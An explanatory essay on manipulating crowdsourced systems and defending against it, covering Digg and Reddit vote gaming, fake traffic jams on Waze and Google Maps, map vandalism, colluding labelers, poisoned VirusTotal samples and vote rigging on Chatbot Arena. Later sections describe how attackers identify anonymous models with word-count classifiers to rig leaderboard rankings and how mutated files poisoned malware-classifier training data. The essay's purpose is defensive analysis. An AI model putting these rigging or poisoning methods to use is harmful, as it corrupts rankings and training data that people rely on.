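In 2006, Digg users accused a "cabal" of top users of automatically voting for each other's stories. Digg's founder, Kevin Rose, announced that the site would take the diversity of a story's voters into account, and the top-ranked user quit, as Search Engine Watch's *Digg To Change System To Stem Gaming; Top Digger Quits* reported. Digg never published the formula, but the idea was that 43 votes from people who rarely agree are better evidence of wide interest than 43 from people who always vote together.

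Lerman repeated the measurements that November. Half of the front-page stories now came from the top 300 users instead of the top 25. Stories from higher-ranked users got 76 percent as many votes as those from lower-ranked users, up from 57 percent. This suggests that Digg was promoting fewer stories just because of who had submitted them. But Lerman compared only about a day's submissions from each month, and Digg's audience had grown in between.

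Lerman warned that the discount might discourage people from making friends on the site, since it would make their votes count for less. Another rule, based on Lerman's model, would require 1.5 votes for each of the submitter's followers, so someone with 160 followers would need 240 votes. This would stop weak stories by popular users, but a manipulator could avoid it by submitting from an account with no followers.

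Digg strengthened the diversity rule in January 2008. BetaNews' *Digg overhauls its definition of 'popular' articles* (2008) described the change as requiring votes from the right kind of people instead of from enough people. One story took 156 votes to reach the front page, when fewer than 100 would have been enough a week before, according to Search Engine Land's *Digg Updates Algorithm*. Four top users said in an open letter that they would stop submitting stories, Computerworld reported. Their complaints included a "lack of transparency" and "flagrant disrespect of top users," as quoted in Gawker's *How The Internet's Biggest Social News Site Saved Itself (Again)*.

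Rose and Digg's chief executive, Jay Adelson, joined the protesters' online chat. They explained that the rule looked at users' overall behavior and didn't necessarily penalize friends for voting alike, according to Techipedia's *Kevin Rose and Jay Adelson Respond to Digg Complaints*. The protesters objected that few ordinary users looked at the queue, so the new voters the rule required might not exist. An analysis covered in Search Engine Roundtable's *Digg's Algorithm Cut Front Page Promotions by 38%* (2008) partly supports their objection, but a drop in promotions doesn't show whether Digg was rejecting good stories or bad ones.

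A diversity rule for upvotes also doesn't protect against coordinated negative votes. Digg users could "bury" a story, and if enough of them did, Digg removed it for good. In 2010, a pseudonymous blogger accused a conservative group, the Digg Patriots, of burying liberal stories for a year. Its members had moved to a private email list after Digg removed its messaging feature, so the removal had hidden their coordination from the company without stopping it. The blogger estimated that the group could gather 29 people on a good night. That is few for a site of Digg's size, but a new story in the queue had few other voters to outweigh them. Digg refused to disclose which users had buried which stories.

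Digg dropped the bury button three weeks later in a redesign that users hated, and restored it that November. By then, much of its audience had left for Reddit.

### Digg's return in 2026

Rose and one of Reddit's founders, Alexis Ohanian, bought Digg back in 2025. On January 14, 2026, they opened to the public a new version that included voting, and they closed it two months later. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, blamed the difficulty of attracting users to a new site and an "unprecedented" number of bots. He wrote that a site has lost its foundation when people can't trust that its votes and comments are real, according to the Daily Dot. He said other sites had bots too, but they hurt Digg more "because trust is the product," 9to5Mac reported.

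Spammers arrived within hours. They had noticed that Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so the old name made the site worth attacking before it had many honest users to outvote the bots. They would have had less reason to attack a site with a less valuable domain, or one that told search engines to ignore its links.

In May, Digg reopened as a site that collects news about AI. Instead of relying on public votes, it now follows 1,000 researchers, investors and commentators on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. A spammer can't get onto that list by creating more accounts, but ordinary readers can't influence the ranking either. Manipulators might still try to persuade or pay some of the 1,000, as marketers once did with Digg's top users.

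### Brigades and Reddit's defenses

Reddit consists of thousands of communities, or subreddits, run by volunteer moderators. Brigades often form when a member of one subreddit posts a link to a discussion in another and others follow it to vote. Some organizers ask for votes, while others expect an angry audience to vote without being asked. Organizers can also use another site, where Reddit can't see the request, as the Digg Patriots did when they targeted Digg.

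Reddit's rules prohibit content manipulation, which includes interfering with or disrupting communities, according to its *AB 587 Terms of Service Report (Q4 2023)*, filed with the State of California. The rule covers brigades of real people as well as fake accounts. It doesn't make clear whether someone breaks it by following a link to a discussion, reading it and voting sincerely.

Reddit says its systems now revoke nearly two million inauthentic votes a day, according to Engadget's *Reddit to combat AI with more AI*. The company hasn't described how they work. Outsiders can't judge how well the systems perform without knowing the total number of votes, how many Reddit wrongly revokes, and how many inauthentic ones it misses. Changes in such counts are also hard to interpret. Social Media Today took Reddit's latest spam figures as a sign of rising inauthentic activity, while The Star's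 *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026) reported that the company credited better detection.

Silently revoking votes has an advantage over blocking them, because a manipulator who sees an error message will try something else. But honest voters can't appeal a decision they don't know about. Those who found a post through the same newsletter are at particular risk of losing their votes, since they will arrive together and vote the same way.

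Reddit has also displayed inexact scores so that manipulators couldn't check whether their votes had counted. This misled honest users as well. According to *Reddit upvote downvote scoring system recalculation* (2016), the old rules could artificially lower scores and make it look as if many people were downvoting a post. Reddit dropped some of these rules in 2016 and recalculated old scores. As Bitcoin Magazine pointed out, Reddit's measures against vote manipulation also make it much harder for outsiders to analyze votes.

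Moderators can hide comment scores for a period after posting. Muchnik and colleagues' results suggest that this should weaken herding, because voters can't follow a score they don't see. False votes can still change the order of comments, though, and readers lose a quick guide to which answers others found useful. That loss matters most to newcomers, who can't yet recognize the reliable members.

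Many subreddits restrict accounts that are too new or have too little karma, Reddit's running total of the votes a user has received. Suppose a travel subreddit requires an account to be 30 days old and have 100 karma. Fifty hotel guests who join Reddit to report a broken elevator won't qualify until the elevator may already be fixed, while a marketer who prepared accounts months earlier will qualify immediately. Karma requirements also give people a reason to post jokes in easygoing subreddits until they have earned enough. A milder rule would let new accounts post but hold their posts for a moderator to check. Sincere newcomers could then take part sooner, but volunteer moderators would have more work.

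Moderators can also ban a website or restrict a topic. Quartz's *How to get to the top of Reddit* describes Reddit's ban on links to the meme site Quickmeme after accusations of vote gaming. Reddit's news subreddit banned the Russian outlet RT on similar grounds, according to MarTech's *Caught Redd-Handed*. Banning a site that benefits from false votes removes the motive for casting them, but a competitor could cast clumsy false votes for a site to get it banned, much like the sabotage that shops feared from spam links.

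In June 2026, the moderators of r/Biohackers restricted posts about peptides and hormone therapy to a weekly thread. Vendors had been posting about them to influence chatbots that draw on Reddit, as reported in Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). Patients with sincere questions can still ask in the thread, but fewer people may see their questions.

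### Four ways to limit one party's weight

A site can require voters to prove who they are, make them earn their influence, charge them, or discount votes from people who vote alike. These methods work differently against one person with 50 accounts and 50 real people who have agreed to vote together:

| Method | One person with 50 accounts | 50 real people voting together | Honest users most affected |
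|---|---|---|---|
| Verified identity | Gets one vote | Keep 50 votes | People who need anonymity |
| Earned reputation | Has to build up 50 accounts | Keep their votes if established | Newcomers |
| Payment | Pays 50 times | Pay once each | Casual users and people with little money |
| Discount for correlated votes | Loses most of the weight if the accounts vote alike | Lose most of their weight if they do it often | Groups with a shared interest |

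Requiring users to verify their identity is the most direct defense against Sybil accounts, but it does little against brigades of real people. It also creates the risk that a data leak could identify users who discuss their health or their employer. Reddit plans a weaker check, in which accounts that behave like bots must prove that a human runs them without giving a name, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*. This would make automated voting harder, but one person could still pass the check separately for several accounts, unless Reddit can tell that it is the same person.

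Reputation works best when users earn it by being right, as in Resnick and Sami's scheme, where raters gain influence only if they improve predictions. Reddit's karma and Digg's ranking of top users measured popularity instead. A popular user can sell their influence without losing it if the paid posts are rare enough that followers don't notice.

A fee deters people from creating Sybil accounts only if it is high compared with what they can gain from them. Digg charged $5 for early access in 2025. At that price, the 43 accounts that could once put a story on the front page would have cost $215, less than a third of what one top user had charged for a single story. Their owner could also have used them again. A fee high enough to deter someone willing to pay the top user's price would also drive away most people who only want to vote on a few links.

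Discounting correlated votes is the only one of these methods aimed at real people who vote as a bloc. Statisticians have a formula for a similar problem in surveys, where people from the same household or village tend to give similar answers. If n people vote, and ρ is the average correlation between their votes, they provide about as much information as this many independent voters:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

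With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, 20 voters count as 1.9 votes and 200 count as 1.99. The accounts' combined weight never exceeds 1/ρ, which is two votes here. A manipulator can raise this limit by making the accounts vote differently on other stories. If that lowers the measured correlation to 0.05, 200 accounts count as 18 votes.

The formula needs a voting history, so it would treat new accounts as independent. A site therefore has to combine the discount with some limit on new accounts, which affects honest newcomers too. The discount also penalizes people who agree for good reasons, such as 200 amateur astronomers who vote for the same astronomy stories. A site could reduce this harm by discounting the astronomers' votes only on the general front page and counting them in full within the astronomy community. Within that community, it would instead discount the votes of outsiders who arrive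 together.

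## Checking drivers' reports and map edits against other evidence

A navigation app can check users' input against independent evidence, because a road is either jammed or clear whatever users say about it. Digg had no comparable way to check whether a story deserved its votes. The app receives locations from phones as people drive, reports of crashes and closures from drivers, and map edits from volunteers. Each needs a different check because one false location usually changes little, but one false report can reach every driver nearby, and a false edit can stay on the map until somebody notices it.

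### How slow phones become a traffic jam

A navigation app estimates speed from the positions phones send. If a phone covers a mile in two minutes, the app treats it as a car averaging 30 mph. It combines the speeds of phones on the same stretch of road and shows a jam if traffic is much slower than it should be. Because the app tracks phones rather than cars, a crowd of slow phones can look like a line of slow cars. Google Maps once showed a May Day demonstration in Berlin as a traffic jam, according to Technology Decisions' *Little red wagon causes 'traffic jam' on Google Maps*.

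The artist Simon Weckert noticed that mistake and deliberately reproduced it. He pulled a handcart with 99 second-hand phones through Berlin at walking pace, and Google Maps showed a jam on one of the main bridges over the Spree, as The Guardian reported in *Berlin artist uses 99 phones to trick Google into traffic jam alert* (2020). Every phone had its own SIM card and was running navigation, according to Android Authority's *A guy carted 99 phones around to create traffic jams* (2020). The trick worked only while Weckert kept moving, and the jam disappeared when a car using Maps drove past.

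In 2014, a team at the Technion, an Israeli university, created a false traffic jam on Waze, a navigation app that Google had bought the year before. *Exploiting Social Navigation*, by Ben Sinai, Partush and colleagues, describes how the team ran the app on simulated phones that reported false positions. Simulated cars that stood still had no effect, perhaps because many people open Waze before they set off. Slow cars had no effect either, because traffic on the campus where the team ran the test was always slow. Waze apparently compared current speeds with earlier ones, so the team first made the road look fast and then slowed the cars down. Fifteen simulated cars were enough to make Waze show a jam and change the route it recommended.

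The attackers could fake the slowdown because they could also fake the normal speed. If Waze had taken weeks to revise its estimate of the normal speed, the attack would have taken longer, but the app would also have adapted more slowly to a new speed limit. Waze officials later said their system could detect whether a phone was in motion, according to Sophos News (2016). That explains why the stationary cars failed, but not how Waze would recognize simulated cars that moved.

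### How many fake phones it takes

Gang Wang, Bolun Wang and colleagues (2015), in *Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services*, worked out how Waze combined phones that disagreed. They sent groups of slow and fast simulated cars along empty roads and compared the speeds that Waze displayed. This formula fit the results:

speed = (M × larger + A × smaller) / (larger + smaller)

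"Larger" and "smaller" are the numbers of cars in the two groups, M is the speed of the larger group, and A is the average speed of all the cars. On a highway with a 65 mph limit, Waze showed a jam at speeds below 40 mph.

Suppose ten real cars pass at 65 mph and an attacker adds fake ones at 10 mph. Nine fakes would lower a simple average to 38.9 mph, low enough for a jam, but Waze's formula gives 52.7. With 11 fakes, the formula gives 22.5. This is a form of robust aggregation that favors the majority, much as a median does, so the attacker has to outnumber the real cars. Here that takes only two more fakes, and fakes cost almost nothing. Wang and colleagues ran 1,000 from one server with a single internet address. They needed only one to create a jam on an empty road, and they kept a false jam on a remote Texas highway for an hour, after checking that no real Waze users were nearby.

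Under Waze's formula, one passing car could not have cleared a jam made by 99 phones, so Google Maps probably weighed Weckert's phones differently. It may have treated one fast phone as strong evidence that the road was clear, because a car can't drive through a real jam at speed. Such a rule would stop many false jams, but it would also let one fake car hide a real jam, and a motorcycle riding between lanes could hide one by accident.

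### Phones that vouch for one another

Wang and colleagues proposed a defense based on the fact that simulated phones never meet real ones. It works in five steps:

1. The server picks two phones that claim to be within about 80 meters of each other.
2. It tells one phone to broadcast a random code as the name of a Wi-Fi network and asks the other which code it can hear.
3. If the answer is right, the server records a link between the two accounts. Repeated meetings strengthen the link.
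4. The server also links phones to a few trusted public Wi-Fi hotspots, such as those in cafés and hotels, when they connect from there.
5. A program spreads trust outward from the hotspots along the links, with more passing through stronger ones. It adjusts each account's trust for how many links the account has, then ranks the accounts. Those at the bottom are probably fake.

An attacker can create as many connections as they like between fake phones, but can connect them to real drivers only through real phones that the attacker carries around. Because there are so few of these connections, the fake phones gain little trust. The Wi-Fi test worked well on a highway. At about 65 mph, phones less than 80 meters apart received the code 98 percent of the time, while those more than 140 meters apart received it less than 10 percent of the time.

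The researchers had no public data on which drivers meet, so they tested the ranking on a simulated network of 10,000 real accounts and 1,000 Sybil accounts. When the attacker used one real phone, a randomly chosen Sybil account ranked below a randomly chosen real account more than 98 percent of the time, even if that phone had made 50,000 links to real users. When the attacker spread the links over 500 real phones, the figure fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing.

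The method also did worse against small groups, which matter because the Technion team needed only 15 cars. With only 20 fakes, the figure was 90 percent. Wang and colleagues considered that effective, but it means an average fake ranked above about 1,000 of the 10,000 real accounts, so the operator can't use the ranking to exclude the fake without also excluding those real accounts.

One real phone might also pass the codes it hears to many fake ones, so an attacker would need far fewer than 500 real phones. Honest drivers in remote areas would look suspicious because they rarely meet other users. The operator would also have to keep a sensitive record of who had been near whom.

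Ben Sinai and colleagues preferred asking mobile carriers which antenna a phone was using. This provides independent evidence of the phone's location that doesn't depend on whom a driver has met. An attacker would have to buy SIM cards and place equipment near the target road, but the app's operator might have to pay the carriers for each check. Neither defense would have stopped Weckert, because his phones were real, had SIM cards and were at the locations they reported.

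### What a second source adds

Suppose ten phones on one app and six on another pass the same place at 65 mph. Each app shows a jam when slow phones outnumber fast ones. An operator with access to both could accept a jam only if a second source confirms it:

| What has to show a jam | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|
| The first app | 11 fake phones |
| Both apps, with separate data | 18 fake phones (11 + 7) |
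| Both apps, if the second copies the first | 11 fake phones |
| The first app and a speed sensor in the road | 11 fake phones and a real slowdown |

A second crowd of users adds little protection. The attacker needs 18 fakes when both apps have to agree, and would have needed 17 if the operator had pooled all 16 phones. The sensor helps much more because it measures actual cars. If it averages the speeds of 100 cars traveling at 65 mph, the attacker would need 84 real cars at 10 mph to bring the average below 40, which would be a real traffic jam.

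Checking one source against another gives no extra protection if the two share data. Wang and colleagues found that a fake accident on Waze appeared on Google Maps about two minutes later, without any verification. A driver who saw it on both apps might have taken that as confirmation. The researchers' fake traffic jams, however, did not appear on Google Maps.

Requiring both sources to agree also makes it easier to hide a real jam, because the attacker has to falsify only one source's data. In the example, seven fake phones reporting fast speeds on the smaller app would be enough, compared with 11 if the operator relied on the first app alone. The requirement also delays detection if one source is slow. An operator could compromise by warning drivers when either source shows a jam, but redirecting them only when both do.

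### Reports of crashes and closures

Waze shows a driver's report to others nearby immediately, before anyone has checked it. Wang and colleagues found that a report lasted about 30 minutes and that two "not there" answers in a row removed it. Annoyed residents have posted false reports to keep traffic off their streets. The Daily Herald reported that a man named Connor in Takoma Park, near Washington, posted false reports of wrecks and speed traps every rush hour for two weeks before Waze removed him.

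Waze's head of communications, Julie Mossler, was confident that drivers would correct false reports. After a fake accident report, she said, "the next 10 people are going to report that it's not there." According to Android Authority, Google also told reporters that Waze automatically removed a report if several other drivers went through the area. This is a good check because it compares one person's claim with how other people's phones move. It works poorly on a quiet street, though, where ten drivers may take hours to arrive and some stay away because of the report. Ben Sinai and colleagues pointed out that fake drivers could also dismiss genuine reports as fast as people posted them.

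Letting reports expire limits the damage from false ones that no one corrects. McNeal (2026) reported in *Google Maps is flooded with incident reports that won't go away* that in October 2026 some reports on Google Maps stopped expiring and stayed for hours or even days, especially in areas such as Chicago. The cause was unknown, and McNeal described the problem as a glitch, not an attack.

False closures can do more harm than false crashes, because an app will send everyone another way. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed Scotland's A9 as closed and directed drivers onto a single-lane road through three villages. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that some drivers had to reverse to get out. Some residents couldn't leave their homes, according to *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026). Google said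 it had fixed the problem, but users still reported traffic trouble days later. Neither article presents evidence of manipulation.

A similar error had affected motorways across Germany for a few hours on May 29, 2025, the start of a holiday weekend. Engadget's *Google Maps falsely told drivers in Germany that roads across the country* left open whether the app had malfunctioned. Google blamed an unspecified "technical issue," according to TechSpot's *German roads thrown into chaos after Google Maps mislabels highways as closed*. The company also said, as quoted on Slashdot, that its map data came from third parties, public sources and users, but that doesn't reveal which of them supplied the closures. An operator can trace such an error to its source only if it records the origin of every closure.

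These errors still show where a manipulator might succeed. Drivers who believe that a road is closed stay off it, so they can't report that it is open. But people who weren't following the app kept using the A9, and some of their phones were presumably sending Google their locations. Steady traffic at normal speed on a "closed" road is a good reason to ask the road's operator whether it is open. When Google Maps wrongly showed Italy's Brenner motorway as closed, the operator confirmed that it was open, 9colonne reported.

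### Who may edit the map

Data from passing cars will correct a wrong traffic speed but not a wrong name on the map. Google's Map Maker, which let volunteers edit Google Maps, relied on Google reviewers and trusted users to catch bad edits, according to the BBC's *Google suspends Map Maker because of vandalism*. In April 2015, an image of Google's Android mascot urinating on an Apple logo appeared on the map. TheJournal.ie (2015) reported that the edit was said to have come from a user with special editing privileges.

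Editors earn their rank through past work, which doesn't guarantee that their next edit will be honest. A prankster with a high rank may do more damage than a newcomer because fewer people check their edits. Google could have let trusted volunteers correct a street address without review while checking any edit that drew a large shape or changed a famous place.

Google instead stopped approving edits automatically and took moderation away from users, leaving its own staff to check every edit. The backlog grew so fast that Google suspended editing on May 12, 2015. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Takes Down Map Maker After Embarrassing Google Maps Hacks* (2015) reproduces Google's explanation that it would be unfair to let volunteers keep adding to the backlog. If volunteers submit 10,000 edits a day and staff can check 8,000, 60,000 are waiting after a month, and a new edit takes over a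 week to appear. Any review system needs a plan for backlogs, such as checking the riskiest edits first or limiting how many each person can submit.

Google again accepts users' changes to places, addresses and roads. On its current help page, Google treats illegal, offensive, fraudulent or malicious data as spam and warns that it will ban people who submit it. But a ban comes after the damage, and someone who wants to play a single prank may not mind losing the account.

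### Corrections that don't reach the copies

OpenStreetMap is a free map that volunteers edit and many companies copy. On August 10, 2018, a user gave New York City an antisemitic name on the map and vandalized the entries for several landmarks. Volunteers quickly reversed the edits and blocked the user. Almost three weeks later, the name appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and the app of the bicycle service Citi Bike, which all used maps from the company Mapbox.

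Mapbox had copied the edits before the volunteers reversed them. Its software flagged them on August 16, but a reviewer approved the new name by mistake, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). Villarreal (2018) reported in *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* that the vandal had attempted more than 80 changes. Mapbox blocked the rest. In the company's own account, *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, Gundersen explained that the software had detected a change to a major place but hadn't treated the word "Jew" as an extra risk, because it is common in valid names.

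Mapbox fixed its map within an hour of a customer's complaint, but the slur had been live for four hours and could last longer on phones that had saved the map. Correcting the source data therefore left Mapbox's copy and any copies saved on phones still to be updated. TechSpot quoted an OpenStreetMap volunteer who made the same point about companies still using old data.

Gundersen promised redundant reviews so that one person's mistake could no longer put a slur on the map. Mapbox was reviewing 70,000 changes a day and blocking about 50 acts of vandalism. If a reviewer wrongly approves one act of vandalism in 100, one gets through every two days. With two reviewers, one gets through about every 200 days, but only if their mistakes are independent. Two tired reviewers may well miss the same word if their software doesn't highlight it. Reviewing everything twice would also double the work,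 so it makes sense to reserve second reviews for changes to prominent places.

A company can also delay updates to prominent places for longer. New York's name hardly ever changes, so holding a new one for two weeks while volunteers look at it does almost no harm. But the vandalized name reached the apps even after 20 days, so a delay is useless unless the company checks the source again before publishing and drops the edit if volunteers have reversed it.

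Facebook's *MaRS*, an engineering account of how the company updated its own copy of OpenStreetMap, describes a method that makes this easier. Facebook compared its copy with the latest version instead of replaying every edit since the last update. An edit that volunteers had already reversed did not show up as a difference, so nobody had to review it. If Facebook had already accepted the edit, the reversal would appear in the next comparison. A company should check such reversals quickly, because a false name stays on its map until it accepts the reversal.

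Facebook also used satellite images to check whether new roads existed. In 2010, a vandal invented a town called West Harrisburg, with streets drawn over farms and forests. A satellite check would probably have caught those streets, because the vandal could edit the map but not the photographs. Photographs don't show a city's name, though, or whether police have closed a road. Facebook's software approved nearly 90 percent of about 1.8 billion changes, so people could concentrate on disputed borders and subtle vandalism.

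### Switching off a feature

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Google disabled the public display of live traffic there, along with information on how busy shops and restaurants were. *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine* (Culliford, 2022) reported that Google did so for the safety of local communities, after consulting regional authorities and others. The danger was that accurate traffic data could reveal where troops were. BGR's *Google Maps Live Traffic Data Was Disabled To Protect Ukraine Citizens* reported that on the day of the invasion, the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis spotted a traffic jam near the Russian city of Belgorod, where a Russian armored unit had been the day before. The traffic data may have come from the phones of ordinary drivers whom the troops were holding up.

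Fortune (2023) reported that Google took the same step in Israel in October 2023, on both Google Maps and Waze. In both countries, drivers who asked for directions still got routes that took current traffic into account (Silicon UK's *Google Disables Ukraine Live Traffic Data* describes the Ukrainian case). Hiding the traffic map makes it harder to follow troops or find crowds, but a group with enough fake phones could still send drivers the wrong way. To prevent that, Google would have to stop using live traffic to choose routes, and people trying to leave a war zone would then drive into real jams.

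## Combining labels and ratings from people of unknown reliability

A navigation app can check a reported road closure against whether cars are still using the road. Operators who ask people to label items often can't check the labels this way, because they ask only when they don't know the answer. The labelers may be paid workers, volunteers or antivirus companies, and some will be careless or hostile. An operator can ask several labelers about each item and combine their answers, but every method of combining them relies on an assumption that colluding labelers can violate.

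Suppose a travel site asks five people whether each of 125 hotel photos is genuine or doctored. Ann, Ben and Cal are honest, make their mistakes independently, and are each right 80 percent of the time. On average, all three are right about 64 of the photos, exactly two about 48, only one about 12, and none about 1. Dee and Eli work together and always give the same answer.

### Majority vote and test questions

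If Dee and Eli were honest and as accurate as the others, a majority vote would get about 118 photos right. If they lie about every photo, it gets only 64 right, because the wrong label wins whenever even one of the others makes a mistake.

The site can catch such crude liars with hidden test questions. Suppose it mixes in 20 photos that it has already checked and drops anyone who gets fewer than 12 right. An honest labeler passes 99 times out of 100, while Dee and Eli get every test question wrong. A majority vote among the other three then gets 112 photos right. The test uses up 20 labels per person on photos whose answers the site already knows.

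But Dee and Eli may care about only ten photos, all from a hotel that is paying them. They label the rest correctly and lie about those ten. The tests don't include the ten, since the site doesn't know their correct labels, so Dee and Eli get perfect scores and look more reliable than the honest labelers. The majority vote gets about five of the ten right, as it would have without the tests.

Test questions also fail if labelers can recognize them, as a group from 4chan did in 2009. According to Coding Horror's *How Not to Conduct an Online Poll*, Time magazine was letting readers rate candidates for its list of the 100 most influential people, at first without any authentication. The group used programs to cast thousands of votes a minute. It put 4chan's founder first and ordered the candidates so that the initials of the top 21 spelled a message.

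Time then added reCAPTCHA, which made each voter type two distorted words. Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009) explains that reCAPTCHA had the correct answer for only one of the words, which served as the test. The other was a scanned word that software couldn't read, and reCAPTCHA collected people's answers as labels for it. The group could usually tell which word was the test. They tried typing that word correctly and entering the same obscenity for the other word every time, hoping the obscenity would become the accepted label for so many words that their programs could pass by typing it.

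This failed because reCAPTCHA showed each unknown word to several people chosen at random. It served over 400 million tests a week, and the group submitted about 200,000 in total. Even if it had submitted them all in one week, the chance that two people shown the same word both belonged to the group would have been about one in four million. The group went back to voting, now by hand, and restored its message with about 200,000 votes. It could do this because Time let people choose whom to vote for and how often, whereas reCAPTCHA controlled who labeled each word.

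### Estimating each labeler's error rates

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed estimating the true labels and the labelers' error rates together. As *Online Crowdsourcing* (2015) explains, their model gives each labeler a confusion matrix, a table of how often that person gives each answer for each true answer. One person might catch 95 percent of doctored photos but also reject 30 percent of genuine ones. The calculation goes in rounds:

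1. Take a provisional answer for each item, for example from a majority vote.
2. Estimate each labeler's error rates by comparing their labels with the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to labelers who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the site uses a simple version with one accuracy figure per person. If Dee and Eli lie about every photo, the first majority vote gets 64 right. The honest labelers match those provisional answers 71 percent of the time and the liars 49 percent, so the next round relies on the honest labelers and gets 112 right. The liars match only 10 percent of these new answers. When a question has two possible answers, a person who is nearly always wrong is as informative as one who is nearly always right, so the method starts to reverse the liars' labels. It gets 124 photos right in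 the next round and all 125 in the round after that.

The method does much worse if Dee and Eli lie about only ten photos. They match the first provisional answers about 95 percent of the time, and the honest labelers match them about 80 percent of the time, so the method treats a label from Dee or Eli as evidence at odds of about 20 to 1 and a label from anyone else as evidence at 4 to 1. Odds from independent sources multiply, so the two colluders together count for nearly 400 to 1 and the three honest labelers for 64 to 1. The site therefore accepts the false label on all ten photos, even where Ann, Ben and Cal all disagree.

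| Method | Photos right if the colluders lie about all 125 | Target photos right if they lie about only 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 64 | 5 |
| Test questions, then majority vote | 112 | 5 |
| Dawid–Skene | 125 | 0 |

Multiplying the odds is a mistake because Eli's label adds no information to Dee's. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) proposes combining the labels of suspected adversaries into a single set that counts as one more labeler. This keeps any true information they provide, but the operator has to identify them first, and Dee and Eli are hard to tell apart from two careful people who agree because they are right.

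Even without collusion, the method is only guaranteed to reach a solution that small adjustments can't improve, which may not be the best one. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (Gao and Zhou, 2013) showed that the method can accurately estimate both the labels and people's abilities, but also found pitfalls when comparing it with majority voting.

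Simulations have given more encouraging results than the ten photos would suggest, but the simulated attackers were cruder. *Confident in the Crowd* (2021) added up to 40 saboteurs to 40 ordinary workers and five experts. Two probabilistic methods stayed accurate until saboteurs made up about 35 percent of the workers, although their results became more erratic. A weighted majority vote became less accurate than a plain one at about 30 percent. *Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) added colluders who all gave the same label, until they supplied half of all labels. An adjusted majority vote held up much better than a plain one. However, these colluders answered every task, while real ones can choose which tasks to target.

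### When the colluders are a majority

If Cal joins Dee and Eli, no method that uses only the labels can reliably tell which photos are doctored. Suppose Ann and Ben call a photo doctored and the other three call it genuine. The labels are the same whether the three are lying about a doctored photo or the two are lying about a genuine one. This is also true of the whole set of photos, since any labels the three could produce by lying about certain photos could also appear if they told the truth and Ann and Ben were wrong. A method that has only the labels must give the same answers in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Assuming that most labelers are honest decides between the two cases, but here it leads the site to accept the false labels, because the liars are the majority.

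The site therefore needs evidence from outside the labels, such as a visit to the hotel. It can also make colluding majorities rare by assigning photos to labelers at random, as reCAPTCHA did with words. If 2 percent of a large pool collude and the site draws five labelers for each photo, colluders will be the majority on about one photo in 13,000. This protection disappears if labelers choose their own items, or if one party can fill the pool with Sybil accounts.

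### Mutated files on VirusTotal

On VirusTotal, anyone can upload a file and see how dozens of antivirus products classify it. Security companies and researchers also collect malware there to train their own classifiers. MITRE's catalog of attacks includes a 2020 case in which researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Many of the samples had been uploaded within a short period. They all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 percent similar. Somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to turn a real sample into many variants. Several antivirus vendors classified the variants as the ransomware, even though most of them wouldn't run.

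The attacker didn't have to control any labelers. The vendors were presumably honest, but the files misled them all in the same way, so Dawid–Skene would have treated their agreement as stronger evidence than it was. The label is defensible, because a broken copy of ransomware does come from that family, and blocking it hurts nobody. But a classifier trained on many near-duplicates could learn accidental features of one file and then block harmless programs that share them.

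An operator can reduce this risk by grouping near-identical files and counting each group once. Running each file on an isolated machine provides independent evidence, but some malware stays inactive when it detects such a machine, so a file that does nothing may still be malicious.

The case is poorly documented. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown and cites no references. The entry in AVID (2023), a database of AI vulnerabilities, repeats MITRE's description. MITRE says the files poisoned the data that models use to recognize this ransomware, but names no product that made a mistake because of them.

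### Recognizing models on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A user types a prompt, two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously, and the user picks the better answer before the site reveals their names. The site then gives each model a score that fits all the votes. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

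1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that is 100 points ahead should win 64 percent of the time. Test questions don't help much here because people can honestly prefer either answer. The ranking depends instead on voters not knowing which model they are voting for.

Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that voters could find out which model wrote an answer. Asking a model who it was usually revealed its family, but the site already discarded votes in which an answer gave a name. So the researchers collected answers from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. The classifiers recognized a chosen model's answers 92 to 96 percent of the time with ordinary English prompts, and even more often with math problems and prompts in other languages.

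They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target model seemed to be present, starting from about 1.7 million real votes. Moving the fifth-ranked model up to fourth took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. Because the target rarely came up, the attacker had to submit 18,000 prompts to cast the 322 votes and 206,000 to cast the 3,127. The lowest-ranked model rose four places with only 381 votes because it had far fewer honest votes.

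*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attackers can also raise a target model's rank by voting on matchups between other models. The site calculates all the scores together, so a vote between any two models can shift a third model's score. If the target has often beaten some other model, every vote for that model makes the target's past wins count for more. With 20,000 simulated votes, an attacker who voted only when the target appeared raised it by about four places on average, while one who used every matchup to help the target raised it by about ten. The second method raised the target by five or six places even when the target never appeared.

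Detectors can still recognize newer models from their answers. *InterPol* (Cho and Kim, 2026) tested whether detectors could tell which answer in a pair came from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. On prompts from the Arena, a detector using word counts was right 71 to 89 percent of the time, and a language model trained for the task was right 91 to 100 percent of the time.

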